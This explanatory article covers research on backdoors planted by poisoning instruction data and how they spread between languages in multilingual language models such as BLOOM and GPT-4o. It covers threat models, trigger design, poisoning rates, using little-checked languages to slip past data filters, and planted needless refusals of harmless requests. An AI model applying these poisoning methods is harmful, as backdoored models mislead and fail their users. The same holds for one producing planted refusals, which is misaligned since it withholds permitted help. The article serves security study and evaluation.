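# How backdoors and safety attacks spread between languages in multilingual language models

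## Multilingual instruction tuning, poisoned data and backdoors

A multilingual language model reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers pre-train the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. They then usually apply instruction tuning, which means training the model on pairs of instructions and good answers so that it follows instructions. Outsiders can influence the data at both stages. In data poisoning, an attacker puts tampered examples into the training data. This can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a word, a sentence or a topic.

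Most early research on backdoors in language models dealt with English. In a multilingual model, an attacker who poisons the training data in one language may also change the model's behaviour in languages whose data was not poisoned. This is a case of cross-lingual transfer. A less targeted attack trains a model further on harmful examples so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and this effect may also spread to languages the attacker did not use.

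### One set of weights for many languages

Suppose a developer tunes a model on M languages. Each language m has its own data set D<sub>m</sub>, a list of instructions x with their answers y. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, a study of backdoors that cross languages, write the aim of the training as a search for the weights θ that make all the answers together as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_m} \log P(y \mid x; \theta)$$

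Here P(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to answer y given instruction x. The inner sum runs over the examples of one language and the outer sum over the languages. Each language has its own data set, but all languages share the same θ, so a training step that makes a Thai answer more probable also changes the weights the model uses for French. The formula has no term for whether y is a good answer, so a tampered pair counts as much as a clean one.

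Experiments with unpoisoned data suggest that behaviour learned in one language mostly carries over to others. Shared weights do not guarantee this, because the language of an input is easy to recognise and a model could in principle learn a separate behaviour for each. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, translated 4,640 English training examples into 11 other languages and tuned 12 copies of Google's PaLM 2-S, one per language. A larger model compared each copy's answers in a given language with those of the copy tuned on that language, on a scale where 50 means equally good. Even the copy with the lowest average, the one tuned on Hindi, scored above 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. Replacing 40 English examples with examples in other languages improved the results further, including in languages absent from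 the tuning data.

Shaham's team also found no strong correlation between the transfer and either the similarity of two languages, which they examined among seven Slavic ones, or the amount of pre-training text in a language. According to *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024), tuning on English alone works for other languages only if the developer considers those languages when choosing the training settings and has enough data. The same paper reports that answers outside English are less factually reliable.

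This transfer saves developers from writing thousands of examples in every language. It might also save an attacker from having to poison the data in every language. But a trigger is a much narrower association than a general habit of following instructions, so the transfer of instruction following makes backdoor transfer plausible but doesn't prove it.

### A backdoor in numbers

In an invented example, a company tunes a cooking assistant on ten languages, with 5,000 examples in each. A prankster has altered 500 of the Finnish examples so that the question mentions marmalade and the answer ends with a remark about penguins. After tuning, the assistant answers questions about soup or bread normally, but it brings up penguins when asked about marmalade in Finnish. Finnish is the poisoned language, and the other nine are unpoisoned. The poisoning rate, the share of examples tampered with, is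 10% of the Finnish data but only 1% of all the data, so a rate means little unless it is clear which data it covers.

A tester can check whether the backdoor works in Portuguese with either a translated trigger (the Portuguese word for marmalade) or a fixed string (the Finnish word inserted into a Portuguese sentence). The translated trigger is the more demanding test because no training example paired that word with penguins.

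The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Suppose the tester asks 300 marmalade questions in each of three languages, and penguins appear in 297 Finnish answers, 213 Portuguese and 6 Korean. The attack success rates are 99%, 71% and 2%. The average over all three languages is about 57%, but it includes Finnish, the poisoned language. Only the average over the two unpoisoned languages, 36.5%, measures transfer.

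A high attack success rate also does not show by itself that a model has a backdoor. A model that mentioned penguins in every answer would score 100% without having one. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports the rate alongside clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. In classification tasks, the paper also excludes from the rate any input whose correct label is the one the attacker wants.

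### Backdoors, fine-tuning attacks and translated jailbreaks

Researchers discuss several multilingual safety failures under similar names. Two of them change the model's weights, and one changes only the prompt.

| | What the attacker changes | What brings out the behaviour | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The weights, often through tampered examples | An input that contains the trigger | Attack success rate |
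| Fine-tuning attack | The weights, through harmful examples | Any harmful request | Violation rate |
| Translated jailbreak | The prompt only | A harmful request in a language where refusals are weak | Violation rate |

A fine-tuning attack is further training on harmful examples that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, with no trigger needed. The violation rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "backdoor" for cases where an input condition, the trigger, controls the abnormal behaviour and the model otherwise works normally, and "safety alignment drift" for cases where safety behaviour shifts across a wide range of inputs. They add that a single attack can produce both.

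A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it ought to refuse. In a translated jailbreak, the attacker translates the request into another language and, if necessary, translates the answer back. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which models gave more unsafe answers to harmful prompts in languages with little training data. It also notes that safety training data come mostly from a few well-resourced languages. Translated jailbreaks thus exploit the failure of safe behaviour to transfer between languages. A model with this weakness can also be vulnerable to cross-lingual backdoors and fine-tuning attacks, which depend on harmful behaviour transferring.

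### Who could attack, and what each attacker controls

Li and colleagues say the most common assumption in the literature is that the attacker contributes a few examples to a shared data set and controls nothing else. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, assume an attacker who can place some 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and never sees the model's weights. This is realistic for data that volunteers write, because the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions encourages anyone to submit tasks, and some crowdsourcing projects let people sign up anonymously. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) still lists human-annotated and open-source instruction data as the kinds exposed to poisoning. In the multilingual version that He and colleagues study, the contributor has access to the data of one or two languages and does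 not control training, evaluation or release.

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a data set to a company that trains the model and runs it on its own machines. The customer can choose every example but cannot see the weights or the training process, and learns the effect of the data only by sending inputs to the finished model. The risk falls on the people who later use that model.

An attacker who publishes model weights has the most control, because they can edit the weights directly as well as poison the training data. They can also publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that other people download and merge into their own copy of a model. The publisher cannot control what users do after the download, and users often tune the model again on their own data. This may not help users much, since Xu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning did not easily remove the poisoning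 from their models.

### Why a little-checked language is a way in

A contributor of poisoned data has the strongest reason to pick a language whose data few people check. *Quality at a Glance*, an audit by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), showed how little checking some languages' data gets. Its 51 volunteers labeled samples of up to 100 lines from 205 language-specific corpora, which came from five public collections of web text. They found no correct sentences in 15 of the samples. In CCAligned, a collection of translated sentence pairs, fewer than half of the sentences were correct in 44 of the 65 languages examined.

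The averages hid much of this. In mC4, a dataset used to train a well-known multilingual model, 72% of sentences were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size. A developer who looked only at the weighted figure would have thought the corpus was fairly clean. The audit's figures are rough because the volunteers deliberately concentrated on the smallest languages and did not speak all of them.

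Newer collections are cleaner in many languages, but checking remains uneven. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), researchers inspected documents in 22 languages that they spoke. Text in the wrong language made up 0–3% of the sample for most languages, but 31% for Asturian and 11% for Scottish Gaelic. *FineWeb2*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. They used nine languages to design its automatic filters and tested the result on those and five more. Before a last filtering step, roughly a third of the languages had contamination scores above 10%, largely because the software misidentified text in a major language as a smaller related one. The open multilingual model described in *Apertus* (2025) was trained on FineWeb2 text in 1,811 languages, with quality and toxicity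 filters for only the 20 best-resourced.

Even in a middle-sized language, a lot of bad data can go unnoticed. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the Slovak part of FineWeb2, about 26.5 million documents, for systematic defects, and a native speaker checked samples of what it found. The largest find was a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents, 5.32% of the total, which had passed the filters. At its peak it supplied 38.7% of the documents from a single web crawl. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled documents from the farm defective. Each search cost less than three dollars, but such checks still need someone who reads the language.

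None of these audits found a deliberate attack, and all of them concern web text for pre-training. Instruction data are far smaller and come from other sources, including volunteers, machine translation and other language models, so the argument that a neglected language offers a way into instruction tuning is an argument by analogy. More direct evidence comes from machine translation. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran their own poisoned Malay–Javanese sentence pairs through two standard filters, one that checks the language of a text and one that checks whether two sentences match in meaning. With each filter set to discard the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs, at least 97% of the poisoned pairs survived when the researchers had replaced the translation of a word already in the sentence. When they used a cruder method, putting sentences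 from other languages into the data, the language filter removed about half of the poisoned pairs.

### Predecessors in English and in translation

Serious work on poisoned instruction data began in 2023, in English. Wan and colleagues placed between 20 and 400 poisoned examples in five of the ten data sets on which they tuned a model. They then tested it on thirteen classification tasks not used in training, with negative texts that mentioned the trigger, a film character's name. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters (weights) classified nearly all of those texts as positive. The planted behaviour had spread to tasks with no poisoned examples, which makes it easier to imagine it spreading to other languages. Larger models were also easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model erred more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

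Xu and colleagues used the task instruction as the trigger, rewriting it and leaving the texts and their labels unchanged. Their most effective variant had an average attack success rate of about 95% across four data sets, compared with 46% for the best of five methods that altered the texts.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes data poisoning without a backdoor, in which the unwanted behaviour needs no trigger and can appear in reply to any instruction. The attack keeps the original instructions but replaces the answers with fluent ones that mention a brand name or politely decline a harmless question. The brand name appeared in more answers as the poisoned share of the tuning examples rose from 1% to 10%. Within one family of models, the larger ones were again more susceptible, but the newer Llama 2 was less susceptible than two older models of similar size when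 the share was 5% or less.

Researchers first showed backdoors spreading between languages in machine translation. Wang and colleagues trained a system on English and five languages of South and South-East Asia. They poisoned only the Malay–Javanese data, tampering with less than 0.01% of all the training pairs, and tested translation from Indonesian into English. The planted word appeared in 13% to 20% of the triggered translations, depending on the method. Adding more poisoned pairs raised the success rate for translation into Javanese but made little difference elsewhere.

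The proposed explanation is that Malay and Indonesian share many words, so a trigger in one is often the same string in the other. With enough poisoned pairs, the system learns to respond to that string and ignore the context and the language tag. Indonesian words that do not exist in Malay made better triggers than shared ones, probably because fewer clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones.

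In a second experiment, the team poisoned Tamil–Javanese data with triggers in Tamil script. The attack success rate approached 90% for that pair and was about 62% from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but it was zero from English into Indonesian. The backdoor carried over only through the trigger's string of characters, so it failed where that string could not occur. In later work by He and colleagues, a team of seven that included all five researchers from the translation study poisoned the instruction data of one or two languages and tested the rest with translated triggers.

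## Poisoning one or two languages of an open model's training data

Xuanli He and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2024 and published the final version in July 2025. They ran their main experiments on BLOOM, an open multilingual model. When they poisoned the data of one language, the backdoor rarely worked well in the others. When they poisoned two, it worked almost every time in some unpoisoned languages and almost never in others.

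### How the experiments worked

BLOOM's developers pre-trained it on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages (*BLOOM*, 2022). He et al. mostly used a version with 7.1 billion parameters. They tuned it on six European languages (English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish) and six Asian ones (Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese). They used 5,000 training examples and 300 test inputs per language, and trained for three passes over the data.

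To poison a language, the researchers took a random 20% of its training examples, added a short, friendly sentence to the end of each instruction as the trigger, and replaced the answer. They tested the tuned model with translated triggers. Two other trigger sentences also worked, with average attack success rates above 50%.

The team planted three kinds of behaviour:

- The model answers with a fixed hateful sentence in English. An attack succeeds only if the model produces that sentence.
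- The model refuses a harmless request and gives a believable excuse. In one version the refusal is always in English, and in the other it is in the language of the instruction. Models often apologise and then help anyway, so the researchers used another language model to judge whether an answer was a real refusal.
- The model mentions a brand name, that of a defunct airline. An attack succeeds if the name appears anywhere in the answer.

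The twelve languages together supply 60,000 training examples. Poisoning 20% of one language's data means tampering with 1,000 examples, or 1.7% of the total. Poisoning 20% of the data in two languages raises this to 2,000 examples, or 3.3%. The smallest amount poisoned in the experiments was 5% of the data in two languages, or 500 examples (0.8% of the total).

### One poisoned language

Whichever language the researchers poisoned, the hateful sentence appeared in at least 99% of the triggered answers in that language. The rates in other languages were much lower, averaging 7.5% across the 132 combinations of one poisoned and one unpoisoned language that He and colleagues report. The rate was below 10% in 108 of these combinations and above 50% in only five. Li and colleagues write in their survey that poisoning a single language achieved near-perfect success on BLOOM, but this is true only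 of the poisoned language.

The few strong transfers are hard to predict from how similar the languages are. Poisoning Vietnamese produced the hateful sentence in 85.5% of Portuguese answers, and poisoning Russian produced it in 70.2% of French ones. But poisoning Portuguese produced it in only 0.2% of Spanish answers. Transfer could also be strong in one direction and weak in the other, as with Japanese to Korean (82.2%) and Korean to Japanese (2.3%).

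The languages that transferred best also changed with model size. *Transferring Troubles* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, used a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that Spanish and Vietnamese transferred best. In the larger model, Vietnamese was still near the top, with an average of 19.1% in the other eleven languages, but Spanish averaged only 3.1%. A tester can't assume that the languages that are risky in one model will also be risky in another, even one from the same model family.

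These results also bear on the argument that an attacker would choose a language whose data few people check. Such a language may often be one that the model knows poorly, and a backdoor planted there may not spread far to others. Poisoning German or Thai, which BLOOM's developers had not meant to include in pre-training, gave a success rate of 100% in that language but an average of 0.2% or less in the other eleven. Russian and Japanese were also missing from the planned pre-training data, but the backdoor spread strongly from each of them to one other language.

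Refusals in English spread more easily than the hateful sentence. In this test, the researchers poisoned six languages one at a time, and the attack's success rate in English was above 40% each time.

### Two poisoned languages

For the hateful sentence, He and colleagues' main two-language test poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese. Poisoning both worked much better than poisoning either one alone. Across the ten unpoisoned languages, the average success rate was 0.2% with only Portuguese poisoned, 12.5% with only Vietnamese poisoned, and 65.5% with both. In French, the rates were 0.2%, 4.5% and 100%.

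Poisoning a second language also doubles the number of poisoned examples, but tests with lower poisoning rates suggest that the improvement comes mainly from spreading the examples over two languages. With 5% of Spanish and 5% of Indonesian poisoned, the hateful sentence had an average success rate of over 40% across all twelve languages. Even if the rate in the two poisoned languages was 100%, the other ten must have averaged at least 28%. With 20% of Spanish alone poisoned, which is twice as many examples, the same ten languages averaged 3.4%, and with 20% of Indonesian alone, they averaged 5.3%.

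The experiment doesn't establish why. One possibility is that a model poisoned in one language can learn to react to a particular string of words in that language. With two poisoned languages, the triggers look different but mean the same thing, so the model may more easily link the bad answer to their meaning. That link would then also apply to translations the model had not seen during poisoning.

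The choice of languages also mattered. The team tried nine pairs, each combining English, Spanish or Portuguese with Chinese, Indonesian or Vietnamese. Spanish with Indonesian was the strongest pair for every behaviour except the hateful sentence. English with Chinese was the only pair to average below about 50% for refusals in the language of the instruction. An attacker who could not run this comparison might pick a weaker pair, so the detailed results for Spanish and Indonesian are close to a best case for the attacker. All nine pairs combined a European and an Asian language that BLOOM supports, so the team did not test poisoning two closely related languages or two that the model knows badly.

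### Results by language

The table gives the attack success rates when 20% of the Spanish data and 20% of the Indonesian data are poisoned. The second column shows whether BLOOM's developers deliberately included the language in pre-training.

| Test language | In planned pre-training data | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in the instruction's language | Brand name |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
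| Spanish (poisoned) | Yes | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Indonesian (poisoned) | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| French | Yes | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 96.3% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| English | Yes | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | Yes | 92.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | No | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
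| Japanese | No | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Korean | No | 2.0% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Thai | No | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| German | No | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |

Almost all the results for the hateful sentence and the brand name are near one of the two extremes. The main exception is the hateful sentence in Russian. Refusals in English spread furthest, reaching 60.2% in German and 82.3% in Russian. Refusals in the language of the instruction were harder to transfer, because the model had to both react to a translated trigger and write the refusal in that language.

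### What the averages hide

He and colleagues average these results over all twelve languages, including the two poisoned ones, Spanish and Indonesian. Without those two, the average falls from 61.6% to 53.9% for the hateful sentence and from 57.4% to 49.0% for refusals in the language of the instruction.

| Planted behaviour | All 12 languages | The 10 unpoisoned languages | The 5 of these in BLOOM's planned data | The other 5 |
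|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful sentence | 61.6% | 53.9% | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 74.7% | 69.7% | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the instruction's language | 57.4% | 49.0% | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Brand name | 58.5% | 50.2% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

Even the corrected average of 53.9% describes the risk poorly, because the rates vary so much between languages. The hateful sentence appears more than 90% of the time in five of the unpoisoned languages and less than 10% of the time in four. Only Russian is near the average. He and colleagues do report a standard deviation of 43.9 percentage points across the twelve languages, which is a sign of this split.

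The average also depends on which languages the researchers tested. Half of the unpoisoned languages were in BLOOM's planned pre-training data and half were not, so the average falls roughly midway between the two groups. If the team had tested two more languages like French instead of German and Thai, the average would have been much higher for the same attack. For someone who uses the model in French, the relevant figure is 98.7%.

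A count of languages can mislead in the same way. In the published paper's abstract, He and colleagues discuss BLOOM and GPT-4o together and report success rates above 90% in more than 7 of 12 languages. In the BLOOM results above, the hateful sentence has a success rate above 90% in exactly seven languages, including the two poisoned ones.

### Does missing pre-training data explain the failures?

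He and colleagues say transfer to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai was weak because these languages were absent from BLOOM's pre-training data. Other work on BLOOM partly supports this explanation. *BLOOM+1* (2022), a study of adding languages to the model, treats German, Russian, Thai and Korean as unsupported. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) includes Japanese among the languages that entered the corpus only by accident.

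However, the model's pre-training data included a little text in at least four of the five "absent" languages. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* reports that language-identification software classified 0.54% of a sample of the corpus as Japanese, 0.21% as German, 0.03% as Russian and 0.006% as Thai, compared with 15.7% as French. The model was also trained on 5,000 examples in each of the five languages during instruction tuning.

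The amounts of stray text do not match the pattern of failures. The corpus contained about seven times as much German as Russian, yet the hateful sentence appeared in 46.8% of Russian answers and in none of the German ones. The explanation fits the results even less well when Portuguese and Vietnamese were poisoned, since the sentence then appeared in 100% of Russian answers, 50.2% of Japanese answers and still no German ones. The pre-training data were the same in both tests, so they can't explain the change.

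The attack's success in German also depended on what the researchers had planted. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, German instructions with the trigger never produced the hateful sentence, but they produced an English refusal 60.2% of the time. If the model had completely failed to understand the German trigger, it would have produced neither. In two of the paper's examples of failed attacks, one in German and one in Japanese, the model's answer echoes the friendly sentiment of the trigger sentence, as if it were part of the question. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model could understand a trigger without connecting it to the planted answer.

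The first version of the paper includes another counterexample, from tests on Google's multilingual model mT5. When He and colleagues poisoned one European and one Asian language, the success rate for the hateful sentence in English was 0%, even though mT5's pre-training data contained a great deal of English.

Pre-training coverage is still a useful predictor of where the backdoor spreads in BLOOM. When the researchers poisoned two languages, BLOOM produced the hateful sentence at least 86% of the time in every unpoisoned language that its developers had meant to include. But the backdoor could also spread to languages outside the planned data, as it did to Russian, so testing only the planned languages would have missed it there.

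### Behaviour without the trigger

He and colleagues also compared the poisoned models with one tuned on clean data, using four multilingual benchmarks. A model decides whether one sentence follows from another in XNLI, picks the more likely cause or effect of an event in XCOPA, chooses the right ending for a story in XStoryCloze, and identifies who or what a pronoun refers to in XWinograd.

Poisoning changed accuracy in each language by less than four percentage points. The largest drop was in Thai on XNLI, from 38.5% to 34.9%, and the largest gain was in Russian on XWinograd, from 52.1% to 55.6%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

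The scores are less informative for the languages that BLOOM handles badly. XNLI offers three possible answers and XWinograd two, so random guessing would score about 33% and 50%. The clean model already scored close to that in Thai and Russian, so poisoning could hardly lower its scores.

In the first version of the paper, the team also measured how closely the answers to ordinary instructions matched the instructions in meaning. The score was 0.71 for the clean model and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the poisoned ones, so the poisoned models apparently still answered on topic. Both kinds of test are indirect. A direct test would be to count how often the hateful sentence, the brand name or a needless refusal appears without a trigger.

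### Number of poisoned examples or share of the data?

When Spanish and Indonesian were poisoned, the average attack success rate rose as the poisoning rate in each language went from 5% to 20%, but rose little more at 40%. One likely reason is that success rates in about half the languages were already close to 100%, so more poison could raise the average only through the languages where the attack had mostly failed.

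The experiments by He and colleagues always used 60,000 training examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together. The results therefore can't show which of the two determines whether the attack works. This matters to developers who hope to dilute poisoned data by adding clean data, because dilution helps only if the share is the deciding factor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

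The same team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, so that it would comply when a trigger was present. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success of the attack depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The model generally kept refusing harmful requests that had no trigger or only a similar-looking one. The team summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which b is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the training set:

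$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\,b})}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples to reach a 50% success rate with a training set of 1,000 examples, and about 20 with a training set of 100,000. The exact numbers are uncertain, since Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. They found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo and a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

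These fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data but did not compare a range of model sizes. The finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow comes from the pre-training experiments. The attack's success also depends on how the developer trains the model. In the German-switching test, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning Llama, enough clean training afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

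This suggests that adding clean examples in more languages to a multilingual data set would do little to protect users of the poisoned language. It also makes the smallest attack in the BLOOM experiments look more practical. That attack used 500 poisoned examples, which is at the upper end of what Wan and colleagues assumed one attacker could contribute to a shared data set.

Whether the same rule holds for transfer to unpoisoned languages is unknown. Souly and colleagues used one fixed trigger and did not test its translations. The rule may not hold, since extra poisoned pairs increased transfer only slightly in Wang and colleagues' translation system. Clean examples in the unpoisoned language might also weaken the transfer, but He and colleagues did not test the effect of their number, using 5,000 examples per language in all their BLOOM experiments.

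## Poisoning through a commercial fine-tuning service

He and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o through the company's fine-tuning service. Poisoning a single language was enough for the attack to spread to others. GPT-4o gave the planted refusal in nearly all its answers to prompts with the trigger, in every language tested, including Thai and German, where the attack on BLOOM had mostly failed. But the GPT and BLOOM experiments are hard to compare, and the published results do not include the GPT models' refusal rates without the trigger.

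### Fine-tuning on one language only

The BLOOM model had only been pre-trained, so the poisoned data were among the first instructions it learned from. OpenAI had already tuned both GPT models to follow instructions in many languages. He and colleagues then trained each one further for three passes over data in a single language, with 20% of the examples poisoned.

| | BLOOM, one poisoned language | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o |
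|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction tuning before the attack | None | Yes |
| Languages in the new training data | 12 | 1 |
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clean examples in the poisoned language | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Clean examples in each other language | 5,000 | 0 |
| Poisoning rate, as a share of all the new data | 1.7% | 20% |

The lack of clean data in the other languages probably made the attack easier in the GPT experiments. In the BLOOM experiments, 5,000 clean Thai examples trained the model to answer Thai instructions normally. None of them contained the trigger, so they did not directly contradict the link between the trigger and the bad answer, but they counteracted any general drift towards refusing in Thai. In the GPT experiments, only the models' earlier training counteracted such a drift.

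The higher success rates on GPT-4o therefore don't show that it is more vulnerable than BLOOM. To separate the model's effect from the data's, researchers could tune BLOOM on one poisoned language alone, or tune GPT-4o on all twelve languages with one of them poisoned. He and colleagues report neither experiment. Their comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o is fairer because both models received the same kind of data, but OpenAI runs the training and customers see little of how it works.

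The one-language design matches a plausible situation. A French company might fine-tune a model on French customer questions, some supplied by a dishonest contractor, and then let customers write in any language. Its training data would include no clean Thai examples, and the company probably wouldn't test the model in Thai either.

### Refusals

OpenAI restricts hate speech, so the team left out the hateful sentence and planted two separate backdoors, one that produced refusals in the language of the instruction and one that produced the brand name. They tested both with translated triggers. The excuses in the refusals were polite but sometimes absurd. For example, the poisoned GPT-4o responded to a question in Portuguese about which elements make up water with an apology that it was not a chemistry assistant.

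On GPT-3.5-turbo, transfer followed geography to some extent. In the first version of the paper, backdoors planted in German, Spanish and French spread to nearly all the other languages, with somewhat higher success rates in European languages than in Asian ones. Backdoors planted in Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese spread better to Asian languages. Poisoning Japanese strongly affected only Chinese and Korean, and poisoning Thai affected almost nothing except Thai, with an average success rate of 3.7% in the other languages.

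These differences nearly disappeared on GPT-4o. When Thai was poisoned, the average attack success rate in the other languages rose to 95.0%. When English was poisoned, the average was 97.0%, compared with 70.8% on GPT-3.5-turbo. The success rate in Thai when other languages were poisoned also rose, from 66.1% to 99.4%.

He et al. report averages on GPT-4o of 99.5% with French poisoned and 99.7% with Chinese poisoned. Their per-language results average slightly less, 99.3% and 99.0%, but the conclusion is the same. The table shows the per-language results and those for the brand name.

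| Test language | Refusal, French poisoned | Refusal, Chinese poisoned | Brand name, French poisoned | Brand name, Chinese poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 100.0% (poisoned) | 100.0% | 100.0% (poisoned) | 96.3% |
| English | 99.0% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| German | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Portuguese | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Russian | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 95.3% |
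| Spanish | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Indonesian | 100.0% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Japanese | 95.3% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Korean | 97.7% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Thai | 100.0% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Vietnamese | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 94.7% |

The averages are much less misleading here than they were for BLOOM, because the attack affected every language. For the same reason, the results don't help much in identifying which languages are most at risk.

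### The brand name

The brand name spread less reliably than the refusals, especially on GPT-3.5-turbo. The success rate on that model was above 60% in 11 languages when French was poisoned, but in only five, four of them Asian, when Chinese was poisoned. GPT-4o was again more susceptible. With French poisoned, the average success rate in Asian languages was 94.8% on GPT-4o, compared with 71.7% on GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o's lowest rate with either French or Chinese poisoned was 86.0%, in Thai.

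The attacks on GPT-4o also succeeded between 98.1% and 99.9% of the time for both behaviours on 2,000 inputs from UltraChat, a separate collection of chat data. In the main tests, the model always chose its most probable words. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes output more random, to 1.4, refusals still averaged 95% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Answers in 26 languages

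In another test, the instruction and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, but the user asked for the answer in a different one. The test covered 26 languages, including some with little training text. When asked to answer in Yoruba, a West African language, GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the time if the poisoned language was French and 88.7% if it was Chinese.

This test shows that the model can produce the planted refusal in a language absent from the poisoned data. Because the test used the same trigger sentence as the training data, it doesn't show that a person writing in Yoruba could trigger the refusal.

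The first version of the paper included a similar test on GPT-3.5-turbo, with much weaker results. The success rate averaged 50% across 25 languages and was below 10% in Tamil, Lao, Somali and Yoruba. But the instructions in that test were in English, so the trigger was a translation. The team had first tried writing the instructions in the poisoned language, but neither the poisoned model nor a clean one answered in a different language. The test design changed along with the model, so the jump in Yoruba from under 10% to about 90% overstates the difference between the two models.

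### A transferred backdoor or a general habit of refusing?

He et al. do not report how often either GPT model refused ordinary instructions without the trigger, in the poisoned language or the unpoisoned ones. Their tests on clean inputs cover only BLOOM.

This leaves more than one possible explanation for the high success rates. The training data contained 1,000 French instructions with the trigger, which led to refusals, and 4,000 without it, which led to normal answers. A model could learn from this to refuse whenever the trigger's meaning appears, in any language, or to refuse almost everything except ordinary French instructions. Both rules fit the French data perfectly, and the data included no Thai examples to rule out the second. Li and colleagues would call the first outcome a backdoor and the second safety alignment drift, which they define to include refusing harmless requests.

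The missing quantity is the difference that the trigger makes in each language ℓ:

$$\Delta_\ell = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{trigger}, \ell) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no trigger}, \ell)$$

The attack success rate here measures only how often the model refuses instructions that contain the trigger, so it must be compared with the refusal rate without the trigger. Suppose a model refuses 297 of 300 Thai instructions that contain the trigger, a rate of 99%. If it refuses 6 of the same 300 instructions without the trigger, the difference is 97 percentage points and the backdoor has transferred. If it refuses 285 of them, the difference is 4 points, and the model has mostly stopped being helpful in Thai, with or without the trigger.

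The first Thai users would notice if a model refused nearly everything, but a model that refused only after a certain friendly remark could pass a normal test in Thai and stay in use for months.

Some other results suggest that the trigger did matter. When the researchers ran the inputs for the French-poisoned GPT-4o through a filter that deletes suspicious words, refusals fell from 100% to 58.0% in Thai and from 95.3% to 44.7% in Japanese. If the model had simply refused every Thai instruction, it would have kept refusing after the filter was applied. However, the filter had almost no effect in most of the other languages, including German and Spanish, so this evidence doesn't extend to them. The remaining refusals in Thai and Japanese could come from triggers that the filter missed or from a general tendency to refuse.

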